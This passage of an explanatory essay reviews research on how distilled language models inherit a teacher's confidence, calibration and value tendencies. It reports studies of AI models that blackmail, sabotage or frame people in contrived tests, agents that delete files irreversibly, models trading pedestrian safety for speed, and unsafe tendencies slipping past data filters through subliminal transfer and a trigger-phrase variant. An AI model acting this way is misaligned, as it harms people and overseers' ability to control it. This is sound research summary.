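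Faithful sampling also can't correct a teacher's poor calibration. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that fine-tuning a model on human preferences can reduce its calibration. A student trained on such a model's samples would learn the less well-calibrated probabilities.

### Keeping only the right answers

Filtering out errors removes evidence of the teacher's uncertainty too. Suppose a teacher gets a question right 7 times in 10, and the developer keeps only the right answers. The probability of each answer *y* in the training data becomes

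$$q'(y\mid x) = \begin{cases} q(y\mid x)\,/\,0.7 & \text{if } y \text{ is right} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Once the filter removes the wrong answers, the right answers have a total probability of 1, so the data look as if they came from a teacher that is always right. Changing the student's temperature can't undo this, because the data no longer show how often the teacher was wrong. To recover that, the developer would need a record of how many answers the filter removed for each question.

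If the student learns the answers to the training questions, being certain of them does no harm. But the student also becomes more certain on new questions, where nobody has removed its mistakes, so it can be overconfident there.

A filter that keeps only right answers also changes the stated confidence in the data. For example, a well-calibrated teacher might answer 1,000 questions, saying "90% sure" on half of them and "50% sure" on the rest. It would get 450 of the first half and 250 of the second half right. Keeping only those 700 answers raises the share marked "90% sure" from 50% to 64%, and the average stated confidence from 70% to 76%. The filter also deletes any "I don't know" replies.

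### Copying the words "80% sure"

Even with unfiltered text sampled at a temperature of 1, copying what the teacher says about its confidence may not work. Let *c* be the confidence that the teacher states and the student repeats, *a<sub>T</sub>* the teacher's accuracy on those questions, and *a<sub>S</sub>* the student's. The student's overconfidence has two parts:

$$c - a_S = (c - a_T) + (a_T - a_S)$$

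The student's overconfidence is the sum of the teacher's overconfidence and the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the student's. For the student that copied "80% sure" about tenancy law, the teacher's overconfidence is zero and the difference in accuracy is 20 points, so even a perfectly calibrated teacher can produce an overconfident student.

The student might learn which kinds of question make the teacher sound unsure, such as exact dates or the lengths of minor rivers. If the student also often gets these wrong, the copied phrases of doubt will still help separate its good answers from its bad ones, although its stated confidence percentages will be too high. A developer could test the student and lower the percentages to match its accuracy, but Xi and colleagues warn that such corrections often work poorly on other kinds of question.

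In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, an early study of output-only distillation, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's fluent, assured style, and human raters often liked their answers, but their factual accuracy improved much less. This gave reason to expect that students would be less well calibrated than their teachers, since they could sound as sure while being right less often.

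Later experiments suggest the result depends on what the text contains. The Microsoft student trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers fits the older pattern, since it picked up more of the teacher's phrasing than of its quality. In OpenAI's security tests, students trained on the teacher's full reasoning mostly did better than those trained on summaries, so richer text can pass on more than style. Greater accuracy would reduce the second part of the student's overconfidence, but not the first.

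### "I don't know"

The same difficulty applies when a teacher outputs "I don't know" in response to a question. That output is accurate for the teacher, but a student trained on it may be able to answer the question.

| | The student could answer | The student couldn't answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The teacher answers** | The student learns to give an answer it can support | The student learns to answer where it would have to guess |
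| **The teacher says "I don't know"** | The student learns to withhold an answer it has | The student learns to admit ignorance |

With a strong teacher and a weak student, the top right cell is the biggest problem. If the teacher can answer 800 of 1,000 questions and the student only 500 of those, the training data contain 300 answers the student couldn't have given. The student may memorise those answers, but only the habit of answering may carry over to new questions. This could be one reason why models distilled from a reasoning model declined a third as many questions about later events as ordinary chat models did in an earlier comparison.

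A developer can avoid the mismatch by testing the student before training it. Lin and colleagues describe a method called R-tuning, which sorts training questions by whether the student already answers them correctly. It then trains the student to add a phrase such as "I am sure" to answers to the questions it got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. The training answers can come from any source, as long as the expressions of confidence are based on the student's own results.

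In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to individual steps of reasoning. They had a model write out its reasoning, checked the claims in each step against web searches and labelled the steps as more or less reliable. GPT-5 then revised the final answers to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. They trained the model on the labelled reasoning and revised answers.

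For Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on five tests of long factual answers from 65.6 to 69.1. On-policy distillation from a stronger model that had learned the same behavior raised it further, to 70.6. Training the model to abstain when unsure lowered the score to 30.2, partly because the score rewards including many correct facts as well as avoiding false ones. Luo and colleagues' main results measure factual accuracy, so they don't show how well the reliability labels matched the truth.

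### A direct test on sampled text

Xi and colleagues give the most direct evidence about stated confidence in output-only distillation. They used models, mainly Qwen3-14B, that reason before answering and then state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100.

They also tried to read the model's confidence from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They used a probe, a simple formula that took the activations just before the final answer and predicted whether that answer was right. They fitted it on 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, then tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four collections, with ten answers per question.

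| Test | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6% | 7.8% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 66.1% | 7.5% |

The model's activations therefore contained much better information about its chances of being right than its stated confidence did. On SimpleQA-Verified, it answered about one question in 15 correctly but usually stated high confidence.

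Xi and colleagues had the reasoning model write 20 answers to each training question, replaced the confidence in the text with the probe's estimate, and trained the student, the pre-trained version of the same model, on a selection of the results. In one example, the model gave York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66, so they changed the number to 66 in both the reasoning and the final line and left the wrong answer in place. Another model checked that the wording still fitted the number, because training on a text with "definitely" followed by "35" would teach the student to contradict itself.

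With the new numbers, the student's ECE on TriviaQA was 2.4%, compared with 17.8% for the reasoning model. On the other three tests, average ECE fell from 54.2% to 11.3%. A student trained with the teacher's original numbers stayed nearly as miscalibrated as the teacher. A student can therefore learn either good or bad calibration from the words alone, depending on which numbers they contain.

This was close to an ideal case, because the teacher and student were versions of one model and should know much the same facts. Their accuracy would then differ little, so any miscalibration in the student would come mainly from the teacher's own overconfidence. For a weaker student from another family, a stated confidence that is accurate for the teacher could still be too high.

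The student saw only text, but the developers needed the teacher's activations to correct it. An outside distiller doesn't have these, but it could label each question with the share of the teacher's answers that were right, which needs only samples and an answer key. Xi and colleagues also tried this, and the student was less well calibrated than with the probe. They suggest that the share of right answers includes variation that the model's activations don't reflect, so the student can only memorise it.

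The probe was also much better at identifying questions the model could answer than at picking the right answer to a given question. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the average of its 20 estimates for each question further lowered the student's ECE on the three other tests, to 9.9%. A student trained this way can learn which subjects call for lower confidence, but it is less likely to detect that a particular answer is wrong.

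The confidence number is also only a few tokens in a long text, so it contributes little to the loss in ordinary training. Xi and colleagues gave these tokens extra weight when training Qwen. A developer who weights every token equally may get weaker results, even from text with good confidence numbers.

### Teachers that have already seen the answer

Other experiments gave the student more than text. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of on-policy distillation in which one model is both teacher and student. The student receives only the question, writes an answer and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, including the tokens that state the student's confidence. The teacher also receives extra material, such as an expert's demonstration.

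The teacher is like someone taking an exam with the answers on the desk, so it can reasonably be almost certain. The student learns to state the same certainty without having the answers. In the earlier formula, *c* may be right for the teacher, but *a<sub>T</sub>* is far above *a<sub>S</sub>*.

To repair the overconfidence, Zhang and colleagues have the student attempt each training question several times. They then replace the confidence stated in the training text with the share of attempts that succeeded. Eight attempts per question were enough to remove most of the overconfidence. The student still learns the rest of the answer through ordinary distillation. The table compares the models before training, after distillation from demonstrations, and after the same distillation with the repair.

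| Model and test | Confidence / accuracy before | After distillation | After repaired distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% / 31.0% | 97.2% / 49.1% | 38.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, using tools | 97.1% / 64.7% | 99.6% / 67.6% | 69.9% / 70.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% / 33.8% | 88.2% / 45.2% | 52.9% / 44.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B, using tools | 91.1% / 54.4% | 98.1% / 67.6% | 89.1% / 72.1% |

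After distillation, both confidence and accuracy rose in all four cases, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. For Qwen on science questions, the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The models were very overconfident before distillation and remained so afterward. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation made overconfidence worse, but these figures don't support that.

Distillation made Qwen's confidence less informative on the tool tasks, where the distilled model was almost completely certain about everything. Before distillation, a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs. Afterwards, this fell to 8.5% because most pairs were tied. The repair raised it to 55.5%. But Olmo's confidence on the tool tasks became more informative after ordinary distillation.

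The repair also partly helped on a different subject. When Qwen trained on tool tasks and then answered chemistry questions, its ECE was 59.9% with ordinary distillation and 35.8% with the repair. A model's success rate on one kind of task doesn't predict how well it will do on another.

Overconfidence can also pass from teacher to student through logits. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5-7B to teach 86-million-parameter classifiers to answer multiple-choice algebra problems. Some students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the answer options, and others from the predictions of a probe on its activations.

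| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student taught by the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | About 21 points |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | About 2 points |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | About 6 points |

If the first student had copied the teacher's confidence exactly, it would have been 48 points overconfident, because it was much less accurate than the teacher. Its confidence was also lower than the teacher's, but not by enough to match its accuracy. Comparing the two students shows that the source of the probabilities mattered. But with five options per problem, both students were only slightly better than guessing, so the result may not hold for students that can do the task.

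In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) also compares a large teacher with a small student to show that distillation doesn't necessarily transfer calibration. One remedy in the thesis is to use the student only for inputs on which it is likely to agree with the teacher, and send the rest to the teacher, instead of trying to train away the student's limits.

### Confidence over a long task

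Much less evidence exists about agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. A well-calibrated estimate for each step isn't enough to produce one for the whole task, because it doesn't show whether errors tend to occur together. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it completes the whole task without error 35% of the time if the errors are independent (0.9¹⁰), but 90% of the time if they always occur together.

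A distilled agent also makes mistakes that lead it into situations its teacher never faced, where the teacher's estimates of success may not be accurate. Lin and colleagues call the resulting error the calibration-transfer gap. None of the 120 core papers in their survey tested whether a distilled agent's estimates of success were accurate on tasks it carried out itself. On-policy distillation might reduce the gap, since the agent trains on situations it creates, but Lin and colleagues found no test of that either.

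An agent's stated confidence may also be a poor predictor of its success to begin with. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four models, it didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps the agent had taken. Overconfidence also grew late in some tasks, but averaging over all the steps hid this. Copying a teacher agent's confidence could therefore give the student little useful information, even if the two were equally capable.

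### How people pass on a risk

Human experiments on passing on skills didn't measure what happens to doubt, but experiments on passing on warnings come closer to doing so. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people talk about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. In each of 15 chains of up to ten people, the first person read media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms and then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

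Most of the detail disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that people had added on the way. The messages in different chains also diverged. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth message this had risen to 87%.

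The impression of danger lasted better than the facts. Negative statements survived more often than positive ones, so the messages became more alarming relative to their length. People who thought triclosan was risky tended to pass on more negative statements and fewer positive ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

Moussaïd and colleagues model a listener's view as moving part of the way towards the message, and estimate that it moves 45% of the way. This is the earlier formula for copying and rebuilding with a *λ* of 0.55, so slightly more than half of a listener's final view comes from their earlier view. In the paper's simulations, a neutral message passed among worried people soon became alarming.

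*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) later looked more closely at a single step. Participants read articles about triclosan and wrote a message to someone else. Some had just completed a stressful task involving public speaking and mental arithmetic.

| Text | Neutral statements | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
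| Original articles | 55% | 9% | 36% |
| Messages from unstressed people | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Messages from stressed people | 49% | 14% | 37% |

At this step, unstressed people wrote messages with larger shares of both negative and positive statements than the articles had, and a clearly smaller share of neutral ones. Among statements that took a side, the negative share fell slightly, from 80% to 77%. The steady increase in alarm that Moussaïd and colleagues observed may need several steps to appear.

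Neither experiment checked whether people's concern matched the real danger, so both are better evidence about tone and detail than about calibration. They do support the earlier prediction that people drop qualifications when they pass on a claim. Xi and colleagues' students, by contrast, kept the numbers they were given well enough that their calibration depended on them. In distillation, doubt is more likely to be lost before training, when the developer samples at a low temperature or deletes answers in which the teacher was unsure.

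## Value-laden judgment

A developer can check a student's stated confidence against the facts and correct the numbers before training, but has no answer key for whether peace of mind is worth more than a small sum of money. A student meant to make such choices as its teacher would can learn only from the teacher's choices in the training text and any reasons the teacher gives for them.

### Two rules that give the same advice

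Suppose a teacher model gives advice based on the rule that it should protect the user's freedom to choose. A model whose rule is to avoid anything it could be blamed for would often give the same advice. A developer collects the teacher's recommendations in 100 cases, without any explanations. The two rules lead to different recommendations in five of those cases.

| Request | Protect the user's choice | Avoid blame |
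| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these two job offers should I take? | Compare them and leave the decision to the user | The same |
| Help me plan a solo winter hike. | Explain the dangers and plan the route | Advise against going and offer no route |
| Which of these twelve pension funds should I pick? | Explain how they differ | Name the one most people pick |

A student that learned to avoid blame would match 95% of the teacher's verdicts, and the developer would probably be satisfied. If the student were then used, unchanged, for work where its rule and the teacher's give different verdicts in 40% of cases, it would match only 60%.

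The five disputed verdicts do contain evidence. If an ideal learner considered only these two rules, thought them equally likely and knew that the teacher follows its rule 90% of the time, it would pick the right rule from those five verdicts 99% of the time. But a student model could learn other rules. If all five cases involve outdoor sports, the rule "avoid blame, except in outdoor sports" fits all 100 verdicts. The five are also the verdicts that a filter is most likely to remove as mistakes.

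In a simple version of this problem, Google DeepMind researchers tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash when to check with the user by training it on examples in which a model asked for clarification of vague requests. Gemini then asked for clarification all the time, even when the request was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they were equally consistent with "always ask" and "ask when the request is unclear".

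A student can therefore acquire a tendency to make some kind of choice, such as the cautious one, at a particular rate without acquiring the capacity to work out which choice a new case calls for, given what the teacher gives weight to. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) draws a similar distinction using arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as assuming that division always makes a number smaller, so its success at prediction wouldn't show that it could do mathematics.

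### Why people teach reasons

People face the same problem when they learn from examples. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello describe a novice who watches someone gut a fish by squeezing its insides out through a small hole in the neck. The novice can't tell whether the method works for all fish, for some species or only for this fish. A teacher could settle this by demonstrating the method on one species after another, or could settle it at once by saying "all flatfish can be prepared this way".

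Knowing the reason for a practice helps when circumstances change. In another of their examples, apprentices see adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The sinew's main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting on impact, though it seems to be there to hold the tip on. As long as sinew is available, an apprentice who misunderstands its purpose makes the same arrows as one who knows it. Without sinew, the first might use a copper ring, and the shaft would split, while the second would wrap the shaft in cloth.

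These are illustrations, not experiments, and there is a good reply to them. Henrich points out that people have for generations passed on the steps for preparing manioc, a root that can be poisonous, without understanding what each step does. The wheel experiment in Lille also suggested that a design can improve without people understanding it any better, although Högberg and colleagues, among others, dispute how well the experiment measured understanding. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvement requires only that people selectively copy successful solutions.

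I think the reply is weaker for values than for tools. The manioc recipe works as long as the plant and the steps stay the same, and the wheel builders could measure speed. An adviser keeps meeting new situations, and no one can measure whether a piece of advice gave the right weight to a user's freedom. Selective copying needs some sign of success, and value judgments often lack one.

### Harm avoidance learned from science answers

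Tang and Yen found that text without any value judgments can still teach a model something about values, even though verdicts teach a rule so poorly. Their experiment, mentioned briefly in the discussion of refusals, mainly concerned how models weigh harm to people against success at a task.

Tang and Yen began with Qwen3-32B and 22 unfinished sentences, each with two possible endings. One starts "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". In the harm-avoiding ending, the speaker holds the change back until the risk is gone. In the harm-accepting ending, the speaker treats 2% as low enough to proceed. Tang and Yen trained one copy of the model towards the harm-avoiding endings and another towards the harm-accepting ones. During training, they pushed each copy's activations towards the opposite ending so that it had to learn its own ending firmly.

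The models were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance, the share of these cases in which the model protects the people, was 51% in the original model, 25% in the harm-accepting copy and 56% in the harm-avoiding one. The copies' scores on science and on following instructions didn't change significantly.

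The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science and technology. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every teacher, including a control, had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer per question from each teacher. The table gives the harm avoidance of the students trained on these answers.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
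| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 46% | 31% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 45% | 28% | 52% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 25% | 19% | 34% |

The two altered teachers were 31 percentage points apart, and their students were 28, 23 and 15 points apart, based on one training run each. Tang and Yen trained the Qwen and Granite students twice more, and the gaps averaged 23 and 20 points over all three runs, still well over half the gap between the teachers. Granite and Ministral come from different companies than the teachers, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared model family. The Qwen student comes from the same company as the teachers, but it is an older model with different weights.

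In one test case, a model managing a delivery fleet could halve delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed similar benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher called the risk acceptable, partly because other companies already took it. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher put the duty to pedestrians first and kept the slower routes.

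By the test for inheritance, the harm-avoiding teacher passed on at most 13 points to the Qwen student, 7 to Granite and 9 to Ministral, because the ordinary teacher's answers also raised harm avoidance. The Granite and Ministral students had little or no room to become more accepting by copying the harm-accepting teacher, since they started with harm-avoidance rates of 24% and 14% and the teacher's rate was 25%. Both avoided harm more often after training, so this teacher seems to have passed on almost nothing. In nearly every case the student moved towards its teacher's rate, as the formula for copying and rebuilding predicts. The harm-accepting teacher's answers left students more accepting of harm than ordinary answers would have, but mostly didn't raise their acceptance above where it started.

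The transfer did not require text written by the teacher. In an on-policy version, the students wrote their own answers to the same questions, and training used only the teacher's probabilities for those answers. Students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers then differed by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

### What carried it, and what removed it

Divergence tokens have been proposed as an explanation of subliminal learning, so Tang and Yen looked for them in the science answers. They gave both altered teachers the same preceding text at every position and compared their most likely next tokens. The teachers diverged at about 2% of positions. None of the 40 most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher was related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.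 The pattern was reversed for "hold."

They then excluded those positions from the loss when training some students, and an equal number of randomly chosen positions when training others. The table gives the difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students, in percentage points.

| Positions left out of training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
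| Random positions | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out random positions. Divergence tokens therefore carry far more than their share of the signal, but other positions must carry the rest. This may be because the definition counts only positions where the teachers' top choices differ. If one teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.8, the position doesn't count, but thousands of such differences could add up in sampled text.

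Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers still avoided harm more often than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. Tang and Yen checked the wording of Qwen's paraphrases and found that they kept more than 90% of the words from the divergence positions.

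The model that did the paraphrasing also affected the student. The Qwen student's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points when Ministral paraphrased the ordinary teacher's answers and rose by 18.6 when Granite did. A developer who paraphrases a teacher's text with another model to remove the teacher's influence may just be adding the other model's influence.

Later training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Tang and Yen used 5,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset to train students to prefer the safer answer. Harm avoidance rose from 28% to 66% in the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student and from 45% to 73% in the ordinary teacher's. The gap between the corresponding Qwen students shrank only from 15 points to 13. Plain fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from the same dataset instead lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every student.

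Replacing training answers worked better, as it did with blackmail. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the ordinary teacher's raised the Qwen student's harm avoidance from 31% to 47%, about the same as training on ordinary answers alone. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers replaced.

### More caution or better judgment?

ManagerBench also includes cases in which only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to carry out the task. A student that had learned to judge harm better would protect people more often but not property, whereas one that had only become more cautious would protect both more often.

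Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′*. Let *h* be the share of cases in which a model makes the cautious choice when people are at risk, and *f* the share when only property is. Then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If a model becomes more or less cautious across the board, *h* and *f* move together and *d′* stays roughly the same. A higher *d′* means that the model tells the two kinds of case apart better. Applied to Tang and Yen's figures, it gives:

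| Student and teacher | Protected people | Protected property | *d′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 35% | 7% | 1.1 |
| Ordinary teacher | 46% | 11% | 1.1 |
| Harm-accepting teacher | 31% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Harm-avoiding teacher | 59% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, before training | 24% | 5% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary teacher | 45% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Harm-accepting teacher | 28% | 7% | 0.9 |
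| Harm-avoiding teacher | 52% | 18% | 0.9 |

Harm avoidance moved by up to 28 points, while *d′* barely changed, with differences about the size of the sampling error. The calculation approximates the variation among cases with a bell curve, but it still supports Tang and Yen's reading that the students' trade-off between safety and practicality shifted. The science answers passed on a tendency, with no sign of a better ability to judge which risks matter.

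Even the tendency didn't pass on reliably. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Its two altered copies were 27 points apart, nearly as far apart as the Qwen copies, but the gap between their students was only 14 points when the students were Qwen models, 6 when they were Ministral and less than 1 when they were Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as the teacher, so having the same developer didn't help much. Tang and Yen didn't find out why the effect was weaker.

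It is also unclear how far the tendency extends. The students' refusals of harmful requests followed no consistent pattern, but the teachers hardly differed in their refusals. In a test of agents under pressure, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student used an openly harmful tool in 75% of the cases where it used any tool, compared with 68% for the harm-avoiding teacher's student. Scoring unfinished tasks differently removes most of that gap.

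### An agent that deletes things

A similar shift can occur in agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, such as handling a file that contains an exploit. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained another copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

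The main test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could either delete something or take a reversible action. Two control students learned from teachers that had not been trained to delete. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the same 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion. Dang and colleagues also ran a version in which the student could investigate before acting and its actions took effect.

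| Student's teacher | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, actions carried out | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Llama) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the increase in the plan-only test came from the format of the fine-tuned teachers' plans, not from deletion. The plans were short, with a single action, and the students learned to commit to one action at once, which was sometimes destructive. When the students could investigate first, the controls fell back close to the original model, while the deleting teacher's student stayed about 20 points above them, which is good evidence that it inherited the tendency to delete.

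Results varied widely between training runs. In the plan-only test, the three students chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. Removing one plan that the filter had missed and retraining raised the lowest figure to 27.8%, so the result is unstable. The effect was also smaller when the student and teacher were different models. Qwen2.5-7B students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, and one of the three scored well below the original.

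Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the tendency. The visible actions in the surviving plans were milder than those in the control teacher's plans, so a student that copied them should have become more careful. The filter itself might have carried some information, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and the prompts that survived were mostly those where that teacher was less inclined to delete. But the filter removed few plans from 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, and they still passed on the tendency.

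This experiment also measured a tendency. When a task clearly ruled out deletion, for example because an account was under a legal hold, the students made destructive choices in 0 to 3% of trials in nearly every condition. Training changed what they did by default when the instructions left room for choice. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students didn't learn the rule at all. The comparison is imperfect because that teacher had learned its rule less firmly, but the result fits the earlier evidence that sampled text carries general inclinations better than conditional rules.

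### Adding the reasons

Text that includes reasons should help a student distinguish between rules that lead to the same verdict. In the example of the two advisers, the 95 verdicts on which the rules agree give an ideal learner no evidence about which rule the teacher follows. Now suppose that a teacher that protects choice writes "it's your decision" in 60% of its answers, and one that avoids blame does so in 10%. An answer with the phrase multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by 6, and an answer without it multiplies them by 0.4/0.9. After ten answers, six of them with the phrase, the odds are

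$$6^6 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 1{,}800 \text{ to } 1$$

Ten ordinary answers with reasons can therefore distinguish rules that 95 bare verdicts couldn't, but only if the stated reasons differ between the rules. A model that avoids blame might write "it's your decision" just as often, because the phrase places responsibility on the user, and then the phrase would not be evidence.

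The best evidence on reasons comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text written by Claude models to try to stop it from misbehaving in contrived situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
| --- | --- |
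| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the model acts properly | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right choice in a situation much like the test, yet most of the misbehaviour remained. The advice data worked far better with much less text, even though in all its conversations the user, rather than the model, had to make the decision. In the last step of producing that data, a Claude model compared each answer with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the model's principles, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, misaligned choices stayed at 19%.

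Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results are consistent with this, but the answers differed in more than their reasons. To get answers with more reasoning, they gave the writing model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The owl experiment also used a prompted teacher and an unprompted student. For the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 was both author and student, so some of the improvement could have come from features of the text unrelated to its arguments. Training another copy on the same answers with the reasoning removed would help separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of those features. In *ThinkSafe*, removing the reasoning from refusals made little difference to the smallest student's safety.

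Text can also state principles directly. Before any chat training, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than its wording.

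Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing traits that Gemini was supposed to have. Early versions could name the traits when asked for important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training on conversations that demonstrated the traits worked better, and the effect extended to tests quite unlike the training data, including long exchanges with a user who insisted on a delusion.

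### Testing for the capacity to judge

The Anthropic and Google tests come closer to measuring capacity than ManagerBench does, because the models had to apply what they learned to new kinds of situations. But in Anthropic's blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, the right choice is always to resist the temptation, so a model that had only become more cautious would pass them all. The results therefore show that a tendency can extend to unfamiliar situations, but not whether the model can tell when caution is wrong.

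A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas et al. (*Nature*, 2026) call the facsimile problem. Reading a student's explanations can't settle whether the student understands. A student trained on reasons has practised writing them, so when it gives a plausible reason in a new case, that is weak evidence that the reason determined its verdict.

The example of the two advisers suggests a stricter test. A researcher could train three copies of one student on the 95 cases where the rules agree. The first would get only the verdicts, the second would also get reasons based on the user's freedom, and the third would also get reasons based on avoiding blame. The researcher would then test them on new cases where the rules disagree. In some, like the winter hike, protecting the user's choice means doing more for the user than avoiding blame would. In others, like the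 pension funds, it means recommending less. If training on reasons transfers judgment, the second student should do more than the third in the first kind of case and recommend less in the second kind. If it transfers only a tendency, one of these two students will be more forthcoming than the other in both kinds.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains four base models on one value at a time and measures how much each model's adherence to many other values changes. The results form a table in which *G*(*v*₁, *v*₂) is how much training on value *v*₁ changes adherence to value *v*₂. A table like this for a distilled student could reveal unintended lessons, such as verdicts meant to teach respect for choice having mostly taught avoidance of blame, although each entry would still describe only a tendency.

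*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) more directly tests a model's capacity to apply principles it is given in writing. It pairs each training prompt with a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool, so that no fixed inclination fits every set, and then tests the model on principles and subjects absent from training. It reports that the model's reasoning extends to new principles. A student trained on a teacher's verdicts has a harder task, because it must also work out the principles.

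## What survives when students become teachers

Most experiments so far stop after one student. In practice, a student's answers may train another model, whose answers train a third. Sometimes a developer plans this, and sometimes model-written text reaches later training sets through the web. A trait could fade a little at each step until nothing is left, or it could level off.

Psychologists have studied chains of this kind since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett had people retell "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story unlike those they knew. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, Bartlett's participants changed the order of events, added causes they felt were missing and left out whatever didn't fit their expectations. This happened both when one person recalled the story several times and when each person in a chain retold it to the next. These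 changes are evidence for the disputed view that people rebuild what they learn instead of copying it. But Bartlett had no measure of what his participants expected of a story, so he couldn't predict where a chain would end.

### Where a long chain ends

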